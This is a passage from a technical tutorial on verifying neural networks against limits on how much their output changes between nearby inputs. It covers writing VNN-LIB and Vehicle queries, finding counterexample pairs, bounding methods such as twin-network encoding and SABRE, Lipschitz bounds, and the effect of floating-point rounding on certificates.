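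VNN-LIB has no symbol for absolute value, so each absolute value becomes two inequalities. For |x − x'| to be at most 0.1, both x − x' and x' − x must be at most 0.1. These are two separate assertions, since all assertions must hold together. For |f(x) − f(x')| to be more than 0.3, at least one of f(x) − f(x') and f(x') − f(x) must be more than 0.3, so `or` joins the two inequalities in a single assertion.

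The inputs 0.1 and 0.2 satisfy every assertion:

| Assertion | Value for x = 0.1, x' = 0.2 | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs between −1 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.2 | Yes |
| x − x' ≤ 0.1 | −0.1 | Yes |
| x' − x ≤ 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| f(x) − f(x') > 0.3, or f(x') − f(x) > 0.3 | −0.4, or 0.4 | Yes, the second |

The answer is therefore sat, and the network fails at δ = 0.3.

Changing both occurrences of 0.3 to 0.4 makes the answer unsat, because f changes by at most 0.4 between inputs 0.1 apart. The inequality must be strict because, with `>=` in place of `>`, the pair 0.1 and 0.2 would count as a counterexample even though the limit allows a change of exactly 0.4.

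Setting δ exactly at the network's true maximum is also risky in practice. The 2026 competition required the inputs a tool returned to satisfy the query exactly, but gave full points if the outputs missed their condition by no more than 0.0001. The inputs 0.1 and 0.19999 have outputs 0.39996 apart, so a tool that returned them for δ = 0.4 would have scored as well as one that proved the limit. The rules would not have penalized the tool with the proof for this near miss.

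### Several outputs and other limits

With several outputs, the ∞-norm limit fails as soon as any one output changes too much. The final assertion then needs two inequalities for each output, all inside one `or`. For two outputs:

```
(assert (or (> (- Y1[0,0] Y2[0,0]) 0.3)
            (> (- Y2[0,0] Y1[0,0]) 0.3)
            (> (- Y1[0,1] Y2[0,1]) 0.3)
            (> (- Y2[0,1] Y1[0,1]) 0.3)))
```

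The specification for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and five outputs, needs 20 assertions for the domain, 10 for the distance and one `or` with 10 inequalities. Giving each output its own tolerance changes only the constants in the `or`.

If both inputs are free, half of these inequalities are redundant, because swapping the inputs turns any counterexample in which the second output is higher into one in which the first is higher. This argument doesn't apply to a pointwise requirement, which the engineer can write by fixing the second input with an assertion such as `(== X2[0,0] 0.1)`.

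Other norms are harder to write. The 1-norm of two output changes a and b exceeds δ when at least one of a + b, a − b, −a + b and −a − b does. A network with m outputs has 2ᵐ such sums, or 32 for ACAS Xu. The 2-norm avoids this growth if the engineer squares both sides and writes (x₁ − x'₁)² + (x₂ − x'₂)² ≤ ε². The grammar allows products of variables, but a verifier that handles only linear conditions cannot check this constraint.

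A proportional cap with a floor, |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ max(δ, ρ·|f(x)|), is violated when the change exceeds all three of δ, ρ·f(x) and −ρ·f(x). In the query, an `and` combines these three inequalities, a second `and` does the same for a change in the other direction, and an `or` joins the two.

For a Lipschitz limit, it is tempting to divide the output change by the input change and compare the result with L. The ratio is undefined when the inputs are equal, and VNN-LIB has no division anyway. Multiplying both sides by the input distance solves both problems. A counterexample is then a pair with |f(x) − f(x')| > L·|x − x'|. Assuming that the first output is the higher one, as swapping allows, two assertions can replace the distance and output conditions:

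```
(assert (> (- Y1[0,0] Y2[0,0])
           (* 3.0 (- X1[0,0] X2[0,0]))))
(assert (> (- Y1[0,0] Y2[0,0])
           (* 3.0 (- X2[0,0] X1[0,0]))))
```

With L = 3, the inputs 0.2 and 0.1 satisfy both inequalities, because 0.4 is greater than 0.3 and −0.3. With L = 4, no pair of inputs satisfies both. If the engineer wrote `>=` instead of `>`, every network would fail for every L, because two equal inputs give 0 ≥ 0.

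### Which tools support version 2.0

All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0 of VNN-LIB. Four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the tools could read most of the new files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not support. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

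A verifier that supports the language may not support comparing two runs, because the standard lets it indicate through its command line that it accepts only queries about a single network. The extended track is therefore more informative than a general claim of support. Two of its benchmarks, isomorphic ACAS Xu and monotonic ACAS Xu, with 50 instances each, appear from their names to compare pairs of runs, though the organisers had not yet received descriptions of them.

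| Verifier | Solved, isomorphic ACAS Xu | Solved, monotonic ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 38 | 50 |
| CORA | 32 | 47 |
| NNV | None | 50 |

Every solved instance of the monotonic benchmark was a counterexample, so those results show that the tools can find bad pairs but not that they can prove there are none. The isomorphic benchmark's results include proofs, 46 of them by α,β-CROWN. PyRAT's developers say they extended it to handle queries with several networks. Among the other entrants, SobolBox supported only version 1.0, and Agate did not yet support strict inequalities, which the query above needs. Marabou, which Athavale and colleagues used for their 2024 experiments, did not compete.

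The standard comes with ready-made parsers for tool developers. Daggitt reports that these run 2 to 1,000 times faster than the parsers in some existing verifiers.

### Letting a network generate the pairs

Before version 2.0, Boetius and Leue proposed a way to check relational requirements with verifiers that do not support pairs. They place one auxiliary network before the two copies of f and another after them. The designer chooses the weights of these auxiliary networks directly, without training, so that they compute the conditions exactly.

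The first network generates the pairs. For the small network, it takes an input x between −1 and 1 and a shift t between −0.1 and 0.1, and returns

x and x' = min(1, max(−1, x + t))

The minimum and maximum keep x' inside the domain. For example, x = 0.95 and t = 0.1 would give 1.05, which becomes 1. This adjustment only moves x' closer to x, so the network never produces a pair more than 0.1 apart. Setting t = x' − x also produces any pair that the requirement covers.

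The second network tests the outputs by computing

δ − |f(x) − f(x')|

This number is negative exactly when the pair breaks the limit. With several outputs, the largest absolute change takes the place of |f(x) − f(x')|. Both auxiliary networks need only weighted sums and ReLUs, because

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b

min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b)

|a| = max(a, −a)

Joining everything gives one large network with inputs x and t and a single output. The requirement becomes an ordinary property of one run, namely that the output is at least 0 for all x and t within their bounds. When δ is 0.3, the output at x = 0.1 and t = 0.1 is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the requirement fails. When δ is 0.4, the lowest possible output is 0, so the requirement holds.

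For a Lipschitz limit, the first network passes on any two inputs from the domain, and the second computes

L·‖x − x'‖ − ‖f(x) − f(x')‖

This formulation also uses no division. The second network takes x and x' as well as the outputs of the two copies of f, so the joined network has connections that carry x and x' past those copies.

The shift t can also reduce the region a verifier has to search. In the VNN-LIB query, x and x' each range from −1 to 1, so a verifier that begins with separate bounds for each variable starts from a square of area 4. The pairs at most 0.1 apart cover an area of 0.39 within that square. With x and t, the verifier starts from a rectangle of area 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is 10 times smaller than the square. With five inputs of the same width, the starting region is 100,000 times smaller than it would be with x and x'.

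The method has the same drawback as merging by hand, since the verifier checks a file that nobody deploys. Boetius and Leue did not test it. The method is still useful for a verifier that cannot read two declarations, provided the verifier accepts networks with branching connections, as α,β-CROWN does.

### The same requirement in Vehicle

Writing the negation by hand is an easy place to make mistakes. In a higher-level language such as Vehicle, the engineer writes the requirement itself and leaves the negation to a compiler. Vehicle's *Networks* explains that a specification declares a network by its input and output types and can then use it like any other function. Two runs are therefore just two uses of f:

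```
@network
f : Tensor Real [1,1] -> Tensor Real [1,1]

@parameter
epsilon : Real

@parameter
delta : Real

within : Real -> Real -> Real -> Bool
within r a b = -r <= a - b <= r

@property
limitedChange : Bool
limitedChange = forall x1 x2 .
  -1 <= x1 ! 0 ! 0 <= 1 and
  -1 <= x2 ! 0 ! 0 <= 1 and
  within epsilon (x1 ! 0 ! 0) (x2 ! 0 ! 0) =>
    within delta (f x1 ! 0 ! 0) (f x2 ! 0 ! 0)
```

Here `x1 ! 0 ! 0` selects the single number in x1, and `=>` means "implies". Vehicle's syntax has changed between versions, so the details may need adjusting. The last four lines follow the definition of the output-change limit almost word for word.

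The engineer supplies the model file, ε and δ on the command line, and can try δ = 0.4 and then δ = 0.3 without editing the specification. According to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, the compiler turns the property into queries for a verifier such as Marabou. The compiler also saves a plan that records how the queries relate to the property, and uses the verifier's answers to determine whether the property holds. The verifier must still handle two copies of the network. Vehicle accepts only models with a single input tensor and a single output tensor, whereas VNN-LIB 2.0 allows several of each.

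### Common mistakes

A verifier answers the query it receives, so an error in the query can produce a correct proof of the wrong requirement.

**Units.** In the earlier car example, the engineers divided the radar's tolerance of 1 metre by a standard deviation of 20 metres to get 0.05. If somebody writes 1.0 for the rescaled input, the query compares distances up to 20 metres apart. The verifier may then return a pair such as 30 and 50 metres, and the error is obvious once somebody converts the values back to metres. The opposite error is harder to notice. If the network takes metres and the query uses 0.05, a proof covers differences of only 5 centimetres, and there is no counterexample to inspect. Writing the physical value in a comment beside each constant helps reviewers find both errors. In Vehicle, the engineer can define the conversion as a function and state the limits in metres.

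VNN-LIB has no default input bounds, so the query has to state them all. A missing bound leads to a counterexample with impossible values, such as a negative distance, or to an error from a verifier that requires bounded inputs. A subtler error is to bound only the first input, x, and not the second, x'. Suppose the domain is −1 to 1 and a network computes f(x) + ReLU(50x − 50), which equals f(x) on that domain. If only x has bounds, the verifier can return x = 1 and x' = 1.1, with outputs 1 and 6, as a counterexample even though x' is outside the domain.

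The final assertion of the query negates the limit on the output difference, so it must use `or`. If it uses `and` instead, both f(x) − f(x') and f(x') − f(x) must exceed 0.3. This is impossible because one is the negative of the other, so every network passes. Splitting the `or` into two separate assertions has the same effect, because all assertions must hold together. If an engineer forgets to negate the limit, the verifier immediately returns a "counterexample" whose outputs are close together, such as a pair of equal inputs.

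Three quick tests catch many of these errors. The table gives the answers for the small network.

| Change to the query | Correct answer | Likely cause of the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the condition on the outputs | sat | The input conditions contradict each other, for example because two bounds are swapped |
| Set δ to 0.3, below a change already measured | sat | `and` in place of `or`, or an input tolerance that is too small |
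| Set δ to 1, the full range of the output | unsat | The limit in place of its negation |

The first test is important because contradictory input conditions leave no pairs to check. The full query then returns unsat, which could be mistaken for a proof of robustness.

**Real numbers and rounding.** These tests do not reveal a difference between exact and computer arithmetic. Take the network ReLU(3x) on the domain from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. Over the real numbers the limit holds, since the slope is never more than 3. But a computer that uses `float64` calculates 3 × 0.1 as 0.30000000000000004, so the inputs 0 and 0.1 break the limit. (The small network avoids this particular problem because a computer can multiply by 4 without rounding.)

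The error appears when someone runs the network and finds a tiny violation of a limit that a verifier had proved. Declaring `float64` makes the query accurate, but helps only if the verifier accounts for rounding. PyRAT's developers say it does so when run on a CPU. With other verifiers, the engineer can declare `real` and prove a slightly smaller δ than the system needs, with a margin larger than the rounding error.

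## Checking whether a network meets the requirement

Once the query is correct, an engineer can search for a pair of inputs that breaks the limit or try to prove that none exists. The search should come first because it often takes seconds, while a proof can take hours, and finding such a pair makes the proof unnecessary.

### Searching for a counterexample pair

Most searches use the gradient, which gives how fast the output changes with each input. Casadio and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which varies one input x around a fixed x̂. Each step moves every coordinate of x slightly in the direction that worsens the result. If this takes x more than ε from x̂, PGD moves it back to the edge of the permitted region.

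The same idea works for pairs of inputs. To make f(x) − f(x') as large as possible, the program moves x in the direction that raises f and x' in the direction that lowers it. It then brings both inputs back into the domain D, and closer together if they are more than ε apart. A network with m outputs needs only m searches, because swapping the two inputs flips the sign of f(x) − f(x').

The small network from the first section, f(x) = ReLU(4x) − ReLU(4x − 1), rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.25 and is flat elsewhere. Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0.3, and the search starts with both inputs at 0.12 and moves each by 0.02 per step.

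| Step | x | x' | f(x) − f(x') |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

After two steps the outputs differ by more than 0.3, although the inputs are only 0.08 apart, so the search has found a counterexample.

If both inputs start at 0.6, where the slope is 0, neither input moves and the search finds nothing. The ramp covers an eighth of the domain from −1 to 1, so ten random starting points all miss it about 26% of the time.

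A failed search therefore doesn't show that the limit holds, or even that it probably holds. The largest output change it found is still useful, because the network cannot meet any δ below that. In the Airbus study, the attack found every unstable point, but the researchers knew this only because other methods had proved the remaining points stable.

### Proof, attack and random sampling

Casadio and colleagues define three measures of how close a network comes to meeting a requirement. All three apply to a dataset of fixed inputs x̂ and a condition on the network's outputs for every input within ε of each x̂.

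| Measure | Their name for it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Constraint satisfaction | The share of inputs x̂ for which the condition holds everywhere within ε |
| Survives attack | Constraint security | The share for which a particular attack finds no violation |
| Survives random sampling | Constraint accuracy | The average share of random points within ε that meet the condition |

At x̂ = 0.2, the small network outputs 0.8. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.3 again, the nearby inputs run from 0.1 to 0.3, and those below 0.125 break the limit. They make up an eighth of the range, so 87.5% of random points meet the condition. Because some inputs violate it, no proof is possible, and a gradient attack finds a violation by moving x downwards.

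Random sampling gets much worse at finding violations as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a violation occurs only when each of ten inputs is in the worst eighth of its range. A random point then has about one chance in a billion of revealing it, but an attack can move all ten inputs toward the violation at once.

This happened in experiments by Casadio and colleagues. Random sampling gave a score of 100% for the output-change limit. For a network trained in the ordinary way on pictures of clothing, the verifier Marabou could prove the same limit around only 0.5% of test images. For traffic signs, it could not prove the limit around any image.

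An input with a valid proof survives every attack and every random sample. Either of the other two scores can be higher, because an attack that starts in a flat region can miss a violation that a random point hits. The attack score depends on the attack used, so it means little unless the report names the attack and gives its number of steps and starting points.

When both inputs range over a whole domain, the first measure becomes a single yes-or-no answer, which proofs at individual examples in a dataset cannot provide.

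### Solving for the largest change

A proof for pairs usually starts with self-composition, which joins two copies of the network into one larger problem. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, state the problem as an optimisation:

maximise |f(x) − f(x')| over all x and x' in D with ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε

The answer is the smallest δ that the network meets, so solving the problem once settles every possible δ for that ε.

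A solver for mixed-integer linear programs can find the exact maximum. Such programs contain linear conditions and some variables that must be whole numbers. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number a and a positive number b. Its output y then satisfies four conditions, with a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ b·s, y ≤ z − a·(1 − s)

If s = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y = z, and the unit is active. If s = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the unit is inactive.

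Each switch can double the number of cases, and Wang and colleagues report that exact methods could not certify, within a day, networks with more than 64 neurons. Checking each input separately while the system runs would avoid the second free input, but they consider that too slow for most practical systems. It also can't cover future inputs, which matters if the check has to show now that a car will not collide in the next three seconds.

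### Tracking the difference through the layers

Faster verifiers replace exact values with ranges. A simple method is to calculate the range of each copy's output and compare the two ranges, but this ignores that x and x' are close.

For the small network on the domain from 0 to 0.25 with ε = 0.01, the true largest output change is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Both f(x) and f(x') can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so comparing their ranges gives a bound of 1, which is 25 times too large.

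A better method calculates the range of the difference at every layer. The inputs differ by at most 0.01, so the inputs to each ReLU differ by at most 0.04. A ReLU never increases a difference, so its outputs also differ by at most 0.04. The last layer subtracts the second ReLU's output from the first's. In the worst case, one difference is 0.04 and the other is −0.04, which gives a bound of 0.08.

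That worst case cannot occur on this domain. The first ReLU receives 4x, which is never negative, so it is always active. The second receives 4x − 1, which is never positive, so its output is always 0 in both copies. Adding this information gives the true figure.

| What the verifier uses | Change in first ReLU | Change in second ReLU | Bound on output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate range for each copy | Up to 1 | 0 | 1 |
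| The range of each difference | Up to 0.04 | Up to 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Differences, and which units are active | Up to 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

Wang and colleagues call their version interleaving twin-network encoding. It adds a variable for the difference at every hidden unit, and connects the differences before and after each ReLU with straight lines. If the difference Δ before the ReLU lies between −c and c, the difference after it lies between

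(Δ − c)/2 and (Δ + c)/2

In the small network both ReLUs have the same Δ, because both receive 4x plus a constant. The output can therefore rise by at most (Δ + c)/2 − (Δ − c)/2 = c, which is 0.04. The lines give the true maximum without information about which units are active, because they bound both differences in terms of the same change in x.

The lines are not always exact. In an example with two inputs and two hidden units, the true largest change is 0.2. Analysing the copies separately layer by layer gave an estimate of 1.5, using ranges of differences gave 0.3, and using the lines gave 0.275. The full method certified networks with more than 5,000 neurons in five hours.

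RaVeN, a later verifier by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, combines the bounds on differences with bounds on the individual units. According to Fukuda and colleagues, it distinguishes cases by whether a unit is active or inactive in each copy of the network. For example, if the unit is inactive in both copies, the difference after the ReLU must be 0, however large it was before.

All these methods are sound because their ranges can be too wide but never too narrow. If the final bound is at most δ, the network meets the limit. If it is larger, the network may still meet the limit, and settling the question requires a real counterexample or a tighter bound.

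### Branch and bound

One way to tighten a bound is to divide the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. It first applies a fast verifier to the whole problem. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the problem in two and tries each part. It keeps splitting the inconclusive parts until it proves every part, finds a real counterexample or runs out of time.

Verification around a single input usually splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues published in August 2026, instead splits on the sign of the difference between a unit's inputs in the two copies of the network. One case assumes that the input is at least as large in the first copy as in the second, and the other assumes the reverse.

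On the small network, this removes the error in the 0.08 bound. If x is at least x', both ReLU differences lie between 0 and 0.04, so they are at most 0.04 apart. If x is at most x', both lie between −0.04 and 0, which gives the same bound. One split is enough here because both ReLUs receive the same difference.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours. They first ran RaVeN on every problem and used branch and bound only where RaVeN failed. The last column gives the results for a version that used the same analysis but split individual ReLUs.

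| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting individual ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 9 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 23 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 98 |

SABRE estimates how much splitting each difference would tighten the final bound, then splits the one with the largest estimate. Choosing at random added only 44 ACAS Xu problems instead of 67, and 9 traffic-sign problems instead of 33.

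CIFAR-10 is the exception, because splitting individual ReLUs solved more problems there. Its advantage came from the smallest input tolerance, ε = 1/256, where it solved 16 problems and SABRE solved 5. At ε = 3/256, it solved 4 and SABRE solved 8. Fukuda and colleagues point out that the CIFAR-10 network has many more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. When ε is small, the differences are small too, so splitting one of them removes little of the error. For future work, they sensibly suggest a verifier that can switch between the two kinds of split.

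SABRE is also incomplete. Even when splitting has fixed the sign of every difference, the difference after a ReLU can be anywhere between 0 and the difference before it, so some error remains. Fixing the state of every ReLU in both copies would leave only linear conditions, which a solver can handle exactly, but the number of cases could be enormous.

The results establish less about whole domains than the term "global robustness" suggests. The 587 image problems are regional, since both inputs must lie in a small box around one seed image. A proof for such a box is useful if that image matters, but it does not cover a new photograph. Only the 230 ACAS Xu problems cover a network's operating ranges, and SABRE and RaVeN together solved 109 of them.

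The number of inputs that can differ also has a large effect. In a separate test on 45 problems, SABRE added 41 when an eighth of the inputs could differ and 24 when all of them could. An engineer who knows that some inputs are exact, such as a setting stored in software, should therefore set those inputs equal in both copies.

### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

An upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant also proves every fixed cap with L·ε ≤ δ, so L needs to be calculated only once for all values of ε and δ.

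The simplest bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. This bound holds because, as Luo and colleagues prove, the constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants. A ReLU layer has a constant of 1. For a layer of weights, the constant in the 2-norm is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector.

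The first layer of the small network multiplies x by 4 for each of two units, so its norm is √(4² + 4²) = 4√2. The second layer subtracts one unit from the other, so its norm is √(1² + 1²) = √2. The product is 8, twice the true constant of 4. Multiplying the norms treats the largest change from one layer as the change that the next layer amplifies most. But the first layer moves both units in the same direction, while the second responds most when they move in opposite directions. These overestimates multiply from layer to layer, so the bound can be very loose for a deep network.

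A tighter method considers the layers together. Let t be the change in the small network's input, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the outputs of its two ReLUs. The input to each ReLU changes by 4t, and a ReLU passes on between none and all of a change, so a and b lie between 0 and 4t. The products a(4t − a) and b(4t − b) are therefore never negative. The network's output changes by a − b, and

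16t² − (a − b)² = 2a(4t − a) + 2b(4t − b) + (4t − a − b)²

Every term on the right is at least 0, so (a − b)² is at most 16t². The output therefore changes at most 4 times as much as the input, and 4 is the true constant.

This proof works because of the two factors of 2 in front of the products. Solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose conditions apply to matrices, can find such factors automatically. The standard method, LipSDP, solves one large program for the whole network. Xu and Sivaranjani write that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of layers.

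The paper's own method, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, replaces the large program with a sequence of small ones, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers. It also narrows the range of slopes for each unit by calculating how far the unit's input can move from its value at the centre of the input region.

Suppose the small network only receives inputs between 0.3 and 1. At the centre, 0.65, the two ReLUs receive 2.6 and 1.6. An input in the region is at most 0.35 from the centre, so each of these values changes by at most 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 and stays positive. Both ReLUs are therefore active throughout the region and their changes cancel, so the constant for this region is 0. A bound for the whole domain must be at least 4.

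Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of several orders of magnitude over the traditional programs, and tighter bounds than global methods give. When the region was small enough, their bounds came close to the norm of the Jacobian at its centre. The Lipschitz constant over the region can't be lower than that norm, so the bounds could not have been much tighter. A single input where the Jacobian's norm exceeds L also refutes a Lipschitz limit of L, though finding no such input in a sample does not prove that the limit holds.

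The norms need attention when L comes from one method and ε from another. Most of these bounds use the 2-norm, while ε usually limits each input separately. If n inputs can each change by ε, their 2-norm distance can be √n·ε, so the condition becomes

L·√n·ε ≤ δ

For an image with 784 pixels, √n is 28, so a bound that seems adequate in the 2-norm may prove nothing useful about changes to every pixel.

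### Why exact answers are out of reach

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that the problem stays hard for a very simple kind of network:

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x)

Each aᵢ is a list of weights, and the network's output is the sum of its n hidden units. The output is a convex function of the inputs, so its lowest value is easy to find, but its steepest slope is not.

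Each active unit adds its weight vector aᵢ to the slope, and inactive units add nothing. The Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm is the length of the longest vector that can be made by summing a subset of the aᵢ. For the vectors (3, 0), (0, 4) and (−2, 0), the first two give the longest sum, (3, 4), which has length 5. The number of subsets grows from 8 for three units to about 10³⁰ for 100 units.

With k inputs, known algorithms take time that grows roughly as n raised to a power that increases with k. This is polynomial for any fixed k. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that no algorithm can avoid the increase in the power unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. They credit Froese and colleagues with an earlier 2026 result for general two-layer networks, which can also subtract units.

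Accepting an approximate answer helps more. For any fixed accuracy, such as 10%, there are algorithms whose running time grows as a power of n that does not rise with the number of inputs, k. But under the same conjecture, no deterministic algorithm can have a running time in which the power of the network's size and the power of 1/accuracy are both independent of k.

These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to check. They still explain why practical tools calculate bounds, and why a loose bound does not necessarily mean a tool is badly designed.

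### Attention has no global constant

Language models use attention to combine information from different tokens. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large, so multiplying the layers' constants gives no finite bound for a network that contains it.

A layer with three tokens, each represented by a single number, is enough to show why. Let the tokens be s, c and −c. Attention replaces the first token with a weighted average of all three. To get the weights, it multiplies the first token by each token and applies softmax to the products. The new value is

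(s·e^(s²) + c·e^(sc) − c·e^(−sc)) / (e^(s²) + e^(sc) + e^(−sc))

At s = 0 all the weights are equal and the average is 0. The slope with respect to s at that point is

(1 + 2c²) / 3

The slope is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. For any L, a large enough c makes the slope exceed L.

A small change in s shifts the softmax scores in proportion to c, and the shifted weights multiply values that are also of size c, so the effect grows with c². Softmax alone does not cause this growth, because its Lipschitz constant is only 1/2.

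Bounding the tokens, for example to a size of at most 10, makes the constant finite again because the slopes can no longer grow without limit. A specification for a model with attention should therefore state such a bound as part of the domain. The constant may still be too large to prove a useful δ.

### When rounding makes a certificate false

A property proved for real numbers can fail on a computer that rounds its results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, by Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). Its output should never fall as x rises, which is another requirement that only a pair of runs can violate. This holds in exact arithmetic, but in the common 32-bit format an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994.

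The change is tiny, but it also breaks Lipschitz limits that hold in exact arithmetic. The true slope of SoftSign at 15 is 1/256, or about 0.004. Between these two inputs, the computed output moves in the wrong direction by about 0.02 times the input difference, which is five times the change the true slope would give. Rounding can move an output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are, so a Lipschitz limit can't hold exactly for the rounded network.

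The practical effect may be small for ordinary networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which checks label robustness in exact arithmetic. He found false certificates for all three of its image networks, but only at input distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He also searched ordinary 8-bit images at the distances people use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, and found no false certificates.

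He then added 1,000,000 to every unit in the digit network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel out. In the 32-bit format, numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.123456 rounds to 1,000,000.125, and subtracting the million leaves 0.125 instead of 0.123456.

The altered network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a distance of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that distance to which the network gave a different label. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. An engineer who receives a network from an outside supplier therefore can't assume that rounding errors are harmless just because the network's accuracy is normal.

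Murray's check adds two allowances to the usual condition for a safe label. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the leading logit and a rival. The label is safe if, for every rival,

computed gap − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ limits the effect of rounding on the gap at the original input, and E₂ limits it at every other input within ε. Both are necessary because the Lipschitz bound applies only in exact arithmetic. E₁ bounds the difference between the computed and exact gaps at the original input, the Lipschitz bound then limits how much the exact gap changes between the two inputs, and E₂ bounds the difference between the exact and computed gaps at the second input. If the computed gap is 0.5 and L·ε = 0.45, then E₁ = E₂ = 0.01 leaves a margin of 0.03, so the label is safe. With E₁ = E₂ = 0.03, the margin is −0.01 and the check cannot certify the label.

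The method calculates these allowances layer by layer from the weights and the number format, and checks that no value can become too large for the format to store. An estimate of a spectral norm that is slightly too low could also make a certificate false, so Murray calculates upper bounds on the norms with a method called Gram iteration. It starts from the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is never below the spectral norm, and repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose to tighten the bound. For a matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the true norm is 4, and the successive bounds are 5, 4.28, 4.05 and 4.002. Tracking the rounding errors of this calculation, instead of avoiding them with exact fractions, cut the time for the CIFAR-10 network from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds.

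The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. The table shows how many test inputs the check could certify in the 32-bit format. The last column uses extra measurements from running the same network in a 64-bit format.

| Task | Exact arithmetic | With rounding allowances | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
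| Particle physics data | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The CIFAR-10 network lost the most because its inputs are large compared with the ε in the requirement, and the rounding allowance grows with the size of the input. A network with the same architecture that classifies handwritten characters lost only about one percentage point. The method certified nothing in a 16-bit format, so an engineer deploying at that precision can't rely on a 32-bit certificate.

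This check applies to labels. For an output-change limit δ, a rounding error of at most c in each output reduces the allowed change by 2c, as does an error of the same size from converting the network. The proof assistant Rocq has checked Murray's theorems, but not the Python program that applies them.

Verifying the network's code directly would avoid the gap between the mathematical model and the program, but current tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 short programs, from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong.

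### Reporting the result

The record of a proof should state exactly what was proved. For the small network, a complete statement could read, "For all pairs of inputs between −1 and 1 that are at most 0.1 apart, the output changes by at most 0.4, in exact arithmetic." With several inputs or outputs, the statement also has to name the norms. The record should identify the model file, the verifier and its version, and the number format in which the network will run. If the verifier ignores rounding, the record should also include the margin left for rounding error.

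A counterexample report should give both inputs in physical units and both outputs as the deployed program computes them. For the pair found earlier, the inputs are 0.16 and 0.08, the outputs are 0.64 and 0.32, and the change of 0.32 exceeds the limit of 0.3. If the pair comes from an incomplete verifier, somebody must run the network on both inputs before calling it a counterexample. The report should also state whether 0.32 is the largest possible change or just the first one found above the limit, because a verifier usually stops at the first violation it finds.

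A verifier that runs out of time has found no violation, so an undecided case is easy to misreport as a pass. The report should give both ends of the range in which the maximum change could still lie, along with the time limit and the search settings. On the domain from −1 to 1 with ε = 0.1, plain ranges of differences give the small network an upper bound of 0.8, and the search found a change of 0.32. The true maximum lies between these two values. The network violates a limit of δ = 0.3 and meets a limit of 0.8, but a limit of 0.5 is undecided until somebody narrows the range.

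When a requirement consists of many separate checks, the total should include the undecided ones. If 600 of 1,000 regions have proofs, 250 have counterexamples and 150 are undecided, the share that meets the limit is between 60% and 75%. Leaving out the undecided regions would give 600 out of 850, or 71%, which is accurate only if undecided regions meet the limit at the same rate as decided ones. In the SABRE experiments, 498 of the 817 problems remained unsolved, so the range would be wide.

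## What to do when the check fails

A failed check can have several causes. The network may be unstable, the requirement may forbid a change that the task needs, or the verifier may have run out of time. Retraining takes a lot of compute and helps only when the network is the problem, so it should come after checking for the other causes.

### Finding the cause

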